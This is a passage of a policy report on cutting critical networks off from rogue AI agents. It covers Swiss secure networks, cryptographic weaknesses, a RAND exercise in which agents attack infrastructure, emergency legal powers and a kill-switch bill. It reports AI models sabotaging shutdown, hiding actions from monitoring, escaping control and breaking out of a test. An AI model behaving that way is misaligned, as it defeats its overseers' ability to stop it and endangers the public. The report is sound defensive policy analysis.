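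Anyone with a transmitter can also pretend to be the health ministry, so stations need authentication codes agreed in advance. Some shortwave services rely partly on the internet. Winlink, which amateur operators use to send email by radio, normally passes messages through servers in a commercial cloud, although it also has a radio-only mode.

### Shared lines and the December 2026 findings

450connect has its own radio equipment and core, and SDVN+ runs mainly on fibre that the army controls. The SSFN uses the networks of three carriers, Sunrise, Swisscom and SWITCH, according to Anapaya. SIX describes it as "independent of the internet", which fairly describes its routing but not the lines underneath. Agents that controlled a carrier's equipment could cut the SSFN's links or copy their traffic. Encryption and digital signatures would have to stop them from reading or changing the payments.

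An encrypted link usually starts with public-key cryptography. Two machines check each other's signatures and agree on a secret key over the open line, then use that key in a faster cipher for everything else. The signatures and key agreement are safe only as long as certain mathematical problems, such as factoring a very large number, remain too hard to solve.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses weren't an immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the post-quantum standards, newer methods that NIST selected to withstand quantum computers. They didn't say which systems were weak or how much easier an attack had become.

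*NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who had been briefed on the discovery. Prince told companies to assume it concerned anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two most widely used kinds of public-key cryptography. That is sensible advice about what to replace, but it doesn't show that anyone can break into a bank's link today.

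Entrenched agents probably couldn't exploit the weaknesses yet, because Anthropic and OpenAI have withheld their methods and agents on stolen hardware would be running much weaker models than the ones that made the discovery. But the companies warn that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing research. A network designed now may still be in use in 2040, and its builders can't count on the methods staying secret that long.

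Forged signatures would threaten a partition more than lost secrecy would. Agents that read last week's payments could do limited harm. But if they could forge SIX's signature, they could issue themselves a certificate and join the SSFN as if they were a bank, or sign a malicious update that the other members would trust. SCION's published specification uses elliptic-curve signatures, so the SSFN will presumably have to replace them.

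Switching to quantum-resistant encryption everywhere will be slow. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the NSA told operators of national security systems to list every public-key algorithm they use and to decide what to do about equipment they can't update. US federal agencies have until 2030 to finish the switch. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish theirs in the first half of 2027, but they don't have to update old equipment such as 15-year-old substation controllers.

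The new standards might not last either. In the same week, Anthropic published separate results that weaken the mathematics behind two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. It said the method did not break either standard in practice, but that it was "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. Engineers can reduce this risk by combining an old algorithm with a new one, so that an attacker has to break both, and by buying equipment whose algorithms they can change.

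An older method, in which couriers carry secret keys to each site, could work within days if the equipment supports it. No two sites would then have to agree on a key over the line. A separate key for every pair of SDVN+'s 120 planned sites would mean 7,140 keys. Linking every site to a single centre would take only 119 keys, but an intruder at the centre could then read all the traffic.

### The same suppliers, and the computers at each end

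A closed network can fail all at once. On 23 June 2026, German Railways' own radio network went down nationwide for two hours. According to VDE (2026), an association of electrical engineers, faults in public mobile networks nearly always stay local because operators build in more redundancy.

The SSFN has three carriers but, according to Anapaya's *Built on SCION*, only one SCION software supplier and one certificate issuer. A malicious update from Anapaya might reach all three carriers' SCION equipment, although SIX coordinates updates between them to reduce this sort of risk.

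450connect's customers choose from a list of approved routers. *450connect Expands Whitelist for LTE450 Routers and Smart Grid Devices* (Wolf, 2026) names models from several makers, including Advantech, a Taiwanese company that sells industrial equipment worldwide. Agents could buy a similar router, or take over one connected to the internet, and look for flaws at leisure. 450connect also manages its equipment with software from an outside company, Sitetracker, according to TelecomDrive's *450connect Taps Sitetracker to Enable Radio-based Communications Solution*.

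Users' computers are probably the weaker point, because many of them also connect to the internet. In 2016, thieves broke into computers at Bangladesh's central bank and used them to send payment orders over SWIFT, the closed network that banks use for international transfers. They stole $81 million without breaking into SWIFT's central network, because the orders came from a genuine member. In 2022, SIX announced that the SSFN could carry live interbank payments and that the Swiss National Bank planned to tighten security on participants' own systems.

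SDVN+ has the same problem. The federal government is responsible for the network only up to a handover point in each building, and the canton or company looks after everything beyond it. An agent on a police officer's desktop computer could be inside the crisis network without having attacked any of the army's equipment.

A bank can set aside a few computers only for payments. That would be much harder on the Swiss health network, which connects more than 50,000 doctors who also need email and the web.

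### What could be ready in days, months or years

Within days, a government could set up voice and short-message communication between places that already have radios, trained operators and agreed codes. Engineers with uncompromised routers in stock could also connect perhaps a dozen sites with encrypted links over the carriers' lines. They would have to trust the carriers to keep those lines running, and the links would be only as secure as the computers at each end.

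Extending an existing network could take only months. About two-thirds of SIX's affected customers got an SSFN connection in roughly 17 months, under an ordinary business deadline. In an emergency they could surely have done it faster, perhaps in six months or less, because the technology, contracts and carriers were already in place. The German network's coverage rose from 34% to 90% in about nine months, but this came near the end of more than four years of work. 450connect had won its frequencies in 2021 and begun test operation in March 2023, as 450connect (2023) reported.

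A new physical network takes years to build. The Swiss army's cyber command received the final construction plans for SDVN+ in April 2024 and had connected 21 cantonal sites by the end of 2025, about one a month. At that rate, 120 sites would take nearly ten years. In an emergency, a government could waive permits and pay crews to work nights, but even at three times that pace it would need more than three years, and other governments would be ordering the same switches and generators. Iran spent almost two decades on its NIN. Switzerland started the project for its new emergency radio in January 2026, nine years before it has to be ready, according to Netzwoche's *Bund gibt Startschuss für mobiles Sicherheitskommunikationssystem* (2026).

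Signing up to an existing network in advance is therefore much cheaper than trying to build one in a crisis, but operators don't seem keen. The Swiss civil protection office held workshops on SDVN+ with eight critical infrastructure operators, and two have ordered a connection.

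## Who would decide: crisis simulations and legal powers

Few operators are signing up to separate networks in advance, so in a crisis a government might have to order companies to disconnect. Its officials would have to agree quickly, with poor information, and would need the legal power to give the order. RAND's exercise gives some idea of how officials might reason. The legal powers in the United States and Britain are patchy, and nobody wrote them with AI agents in mind.

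### The Robot Insurgency exercise

Smith and colleagues ran a scenario called Robot Insurgency four times, beginning in spring 2025. Each session took two hours and needed no preparation. The players sat as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, seven of them at the most senior level. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The fourth group consisted entirely of officials, while nine of the 12 people in the third were junior analysts.

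In the first turn, somebody had hijacked self-driving cars, drones and robots and attacked water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks. In the second turn, players learned that AI agents were responsible, had spread around the world and were taking control of factories. The agents made no demands.

Players spent much of the first turn trying to work out who was responsible, because the possible answers called for incompatible responses. They saw an attack by China as an act of war and wanted to deter a move against Taiwan, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. They found some measures worth taking whoever was responsible, including strengthening critical infrastructure's defences and isolating suspect data centres. Disconnecting a waterworks from the internet would presumably also be worthwhile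 in either case, so a government wouldn't need to identify the attacker before starting a partition.

All four groups wanted to cut critical infrastructure off from the attack. They asked for a list of vulnerable infrastructure to unplug but had none, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors. That list names whole industries, such as energy and communications, and doesn't identify specific connections to cut. Players also doubted that the government could carry out a wide shutdown, and they had no estimate of the damage it would do. Some wanted shutdown switches physically built into machines, in case agents had compromised the software.

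They disagreed about the public's role. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. Ideas for attacking the agents ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which could destroy the electronics a partition is meant to save. One group pointed out that agents would probably have compromised the telephone networks, so the committee's orders might not get through.

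The exercise is evidence of what officials would want, but provides little evidence of what would work. The agents couldn't respond to the players' decisions, because the designers had written both turns in advance. The designers also told players in the second turn that AI agents were definitely responsible, though a real government might still be unsure of this after a week. RAND staff took the notes, chose the main themes and adjusted the scenario between sessions, so the four runs aren't independent tests. The missing list is harder to dismiss, since it doesn't depend on how the scenario unfolded.

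### What an American president can order

Private companies own most American telecoms, power and payment networks. Smith and colleagues note that the government would depend on the owners even for information about what the agents were doing. A president would have to persuade the owners to disconnect these networks or find a law that compels them to.

The best-known candidate is section 706 of the Communications Act, headed "War powers of President" in the U.S. Code's *Title 47*. Congress extended it to wired networks in January 1942, seven weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor. A president who proclaims a state or threat of war can close any facility for wire communication, have its equipment removed, or let a government department take control of it and compensate the owner. For radio, any proclaimed national emergency is enough, so a president could close a mobile mast more easily than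 a fibre exchange.

The order could go out very fast. The section requires no hearing or waiting period, and JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) stresses that the president needn't ask Congress first. Presidents have delegated the work to the director of the White House science office, who can act once the president issues the proclamation.

The section might not apply, because AI agents with no government behind them may not amount to a "threat of war". Courts often defer to presidents in a crisis, but a carrier's lawyers could object, and a delay of a few days would give the agents enough time to spread. Blaming China for the agents would resolve the legal doubt but make the diplomatic problem much worse. Officials would also have hardly any experience to draw on, because the section is "little used and largely forgotten", according to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of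 Law.

Section 706 covers communication networks, but gives the president no clear authority to tell a power company how to isolate its control room. Under the Federal Power Act, if the president declares a grid security emergency, which can include a malicious electronic attack, the energy secretary can order grid companies to take emergency measures without notice or a hearing. Each order lasts up to 15 days, and the secretary can renew it. CISA can order federal civilian agencies to disconnect equipment, but it can only advise private operators. In January 2024, it gave agencies about 48 hours to unplug some flawed remote-access devices. No single legal power covers every sector that a partition would involve.

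### Britain's unfinished power

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would create a power that fits the problem better. It would let the secretary of state direct operators in water, energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure, as well as data centres and larger companies that manage other organisations' computers. Ministers currently have no legal power to direct essential services if a group like Volt Typhoon gets into their networks, according to the UK government's *Power to direct regulated entities*.

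The minister would have to believe that a compromise, or the threat of one, put national security at risk, and that the direction was necessary and proportionate. Nobody would have to identify the attacker. The minister would normally consult the operator first, but could skip this if consulting them would harm national security. Each direction would set a deadline. An operator that disobeyed could be fined £17 million or 10% of turnover, whichever was higher.

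The government's example is an order to look for a hidden intruder and, if necessary, remove it. The power to make an operator take or refrain from "specified actions" looks wide enough to include isolating its network. Banks aren't among the sectors listed, though, so a minister could use this power to isolate hospitals' networks but not the payment system.

The bill would also take effect late relative to Amodei's forecast. In *What the Cyber Security & Resilience Bill means for organisations today* (2026), NCC Group expects it to become law in early 2027 and be fully in force by 2028–29. Until then, ministers have less targeted powers. They can have the telecoms regulator restrict a provider's service on national security grounds. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, they can also make emergency regulations covering almost any organisation. These lapse within seven days of reaching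 Parliament unless both houses approve them. The act requires a current or imminent emergency, so it would be hard to use against agents that were only waiting.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

American lawmakers have concentrated on switching off the AI. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9917, on 23 July. It would require large AI companies to keep the ability to stop their models, cut off users and shut the systems down. The homeland security secretary could order them to do so after any of four kinds of incident:

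- a model sabotages an instruction to shut it down;
- a model does something its developer didn't intend, and at least ten people die or the damage reaches $100 million;
- a model hides its abilities or actions from monitoring;
- a model escapes control, for example by pursuing a goal nobody gave it or getting hold of its own weights.

A company that defied an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. It could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime.

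The bill covers only models that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, and only companies that earned at least $500 million from the model in the previous year. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents it as a response to the Hugging Face break-in. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) suggests the bill might not have applied to that break-in, because incidents during "structured testing" don't count and the agents were taking a test. Even if the test is considered to have ended when the agents got out, the revenue rule would exclude the model, which was unreleased and so had presumably earned nothing.

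The larger gap is that an order goes to the company that operates the model. The company can stop its own servers, which would disable any agents that depend on them, but a copy on a stolen server in Finland would keep running because the company has no access to that server. The self-copying agents in the Palisade experiment and the experimental worm both used open-weight models, which no developer can recall. Small models would probably also fall below the $100 million threshold.

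The bill would therefore be most useful in the first hours, before agents had left their developer's computers. Even then, the secretary must determine that an incident "has occurred". Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, and a power company could lose its control network long before the report arrived.

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends in January, when it would otherwise lapse. By 4 December there were three other proposals: the SAFE AI Act (still a discussion draft), the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would let the government block dangerous models. They are aimed at developers, and none of the provisions it describes would isolate a power grid or a hospital from the internet.

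### When to disconnect

Suppose officials do have the power. A simple calculation shows how sure of a warning they should be before they use it.

Take the earlier example of a rich country with 50 million people. It receives a warning that agents are about to enter its critical networks, and it can isolate them now or wait a week for better evidence. Let *p* be the probability that the warning is true, *C* the cost of a week's needless isolation, and *L* the cost of rebuilding if the agents get in. Let *r* be the chance that isolating now keeps out agents that would get in during the week. If the warning is true, assume that the country has to isolate for equally long whether it starts now or later. Isolating now is then cheaper on average if

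*p* × *r* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

or, rearranged, if *p* is greater than *C* ÷ (*C* + *r* × *L*).

The table uses $70 billion for *L*, which assumes that 100 large operators each spend $700 million, as Maersk did. Nobody has a good estimate of *C* for critical networks alone, so the table uses two estimates of the cost of taking the whole country offline for a week, $0.83 billion by Deloitte's method and $5.7 billion by the Brookings method with the American digital share. It shows how likely the warning must be to be true before isolating now is the cheaper choice.

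| Chance that isolating now keeps agents out | If a false alarm costs $0.83 billion | If a false alarm costs $5.7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 14% |
| 10% | 11% | 45% |

On most of these assumptions, a government should disconnect while the warning is still more likely to be false than true. This would be hard to sustain politically. If officials isolated networks every time a warning reached a 14% chance of being true, about six in seven isolations would be false alarms, and operators would probably stop cooperating after the first few.

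Waiting for better evidence can make isolation harder to justify. Suppose officials initially see a 10% chance that the threat is real, isolation has a 50% chance of working, and a false alarm costs $5.7 billion. The threshold for disconnecting is 14%, so they wait. Three days later, new evidence has raised the probability to 30%, but the agents have kept copying themselves and isolation now has only a 10% chance of keeping them out. That raises the threshold to 45%, so on these figures officials still shouldn't disconnect.

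Operators are more likely to close all their connections if they have mapped them beforehand, and they lose less from disconnecting if they have rehearsed it. In an unprepared country, a hurried cut might cause a blackout. If that raised the cost of a false alarm to $30 billion, the warning would have to be at least 46% likely to be correct to justify disconnecting, even if the cut had a 50% chance of success.

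Disconnecting in stages, as the Australian guidance recommends, also helps. If the first stage cost 1% as much as the full $5.7 billion cut and still kept the agents out one time in ten, it would be worth taking even if the warning had less than a 1% chance of being true. Officials could take such a stage by default. OpenAI now does something similar with its own agents, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. When a monitor raises an alert, staff must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI believes this monitoring would have alerted its staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. A day's warning would also be useful to a power company, provided someone passed it on.

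The calculation leaves out deaths. It would also justify disconnecting on any rumour if *L* were set high enough. Officials would do better to agree on the figures before a crisis than during one.

### The case against an easy switch

Governments can abuse the power to disconnect networks. Iran's January blackout, which helped hide the killing of protesters, is the clearest recent example, but the power is a risk in democracies too. In the 1970s a report for the U.S. Congress listed control of "all transportation and communication" among the emergency powers that together would let a president rule without normal constitutional processes. Some people read section 706 as an internet kill switch, and a bipartisan group of senators has proposed amending it, according to Gigafact's *Does president have broad powers over communications networks during wars and emergencies*.

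Secrecy makes abuse harder to detect. In August the British government proposed further powers to make essential services disable or remove a supplier's equipment. Martin (2026) reported in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* that ministers could do this without naming the supplier and could forbid the operator to discuss the order. There may be good reasons not to tell an intruder what defenders know, but people outside the government can't check whether an emergency is real if they can't see the evidence.

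A central switch, like Russia's control centre, would also be a target for agents. They might not need to break into it if they could trick officials into shutting down services by faking an attack. The lower the threshold for disconnecting, the easier this would be.

Leaving isolation to each operator, as CI Fortify already does, avoids much of this. A water company can disconnect its own control network without giving any minister the means to silence the public, and agents would have to deceive or compromise thousands of companies separately.

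The weakness of this approach is that a company bears the losses from its own false alarms, while much of the harm from waiting too long falls on other people. A manager who disconnects a payment network for a week on a 14% warning may well be fired, even if the decision was right. Companies that disconnect independently can also leave one another without services they need.

A government could reduce the first problem by shielding from lawsuits and penalties any operator that isolates its network in response to an official warning, and perhaps by sharing the operator's losses. Section 706 already protects carriers that obey a wartime order to give certain messages priority. Compulsory orders could then be a last resort for operators whose connections endanger others. These orders should expire within days unless a legislature renews them, and they shouldn't extend to home connections. Someone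 at the plant should still unplug the cable by hand, after confirming the order through a channel where agents can't easily forge messages.

### Working without the network

In *Ready for Life without the Internet*, the philosopher Weinberg (2026) argues that governments should require public agencies, utilities, hospitals and firms above a certain size to have "non-network redundancy", meaning the equipment and staff skills to keep working when every computer network is off. Weinberg expects attempts to halt AI research to fail, because stopping the well-known companies wouldn't stop everybody else, and the work is much harder to detect than a nuclear weapons programme. Weinberg therefore thinks society should prepare to switch the networks off and survive without them.

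Weinberg accepts that this would be difficult and expensive, and that switching everything off without preparation would be disastrous. Most organisations would barely function, and the resulting chaos could do the damage the AI would otherwise have done. The paper files, staffed counters and telephone exchanges that people relied on a few decades ago, before they had the internet, have since gone.

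The proposal requires more than a partition of critical networks would, and paper and telephones can't replace everything. No number of clerks could process Switzerland's interbank payments by hand. But a hospital can keep most patients alive at reduced capacity. To do so, it needs printed medication lists, a stock of common drugs, a radio that somebody knows how to use, and nurses who have practised a shift without computers.

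These fallbacks are worth having even if AI agents never become entrenched, because they would also help during ordinary outages like the Rogers and CrowdStrike ones. They reduce the harm a false alarm would do, so officials can act on weaker evidence. They also offer some protection against a government that abuses its power to disconnect networks, since a pharmacy that can dispense from paper records can stay open no matter who cut the connection.
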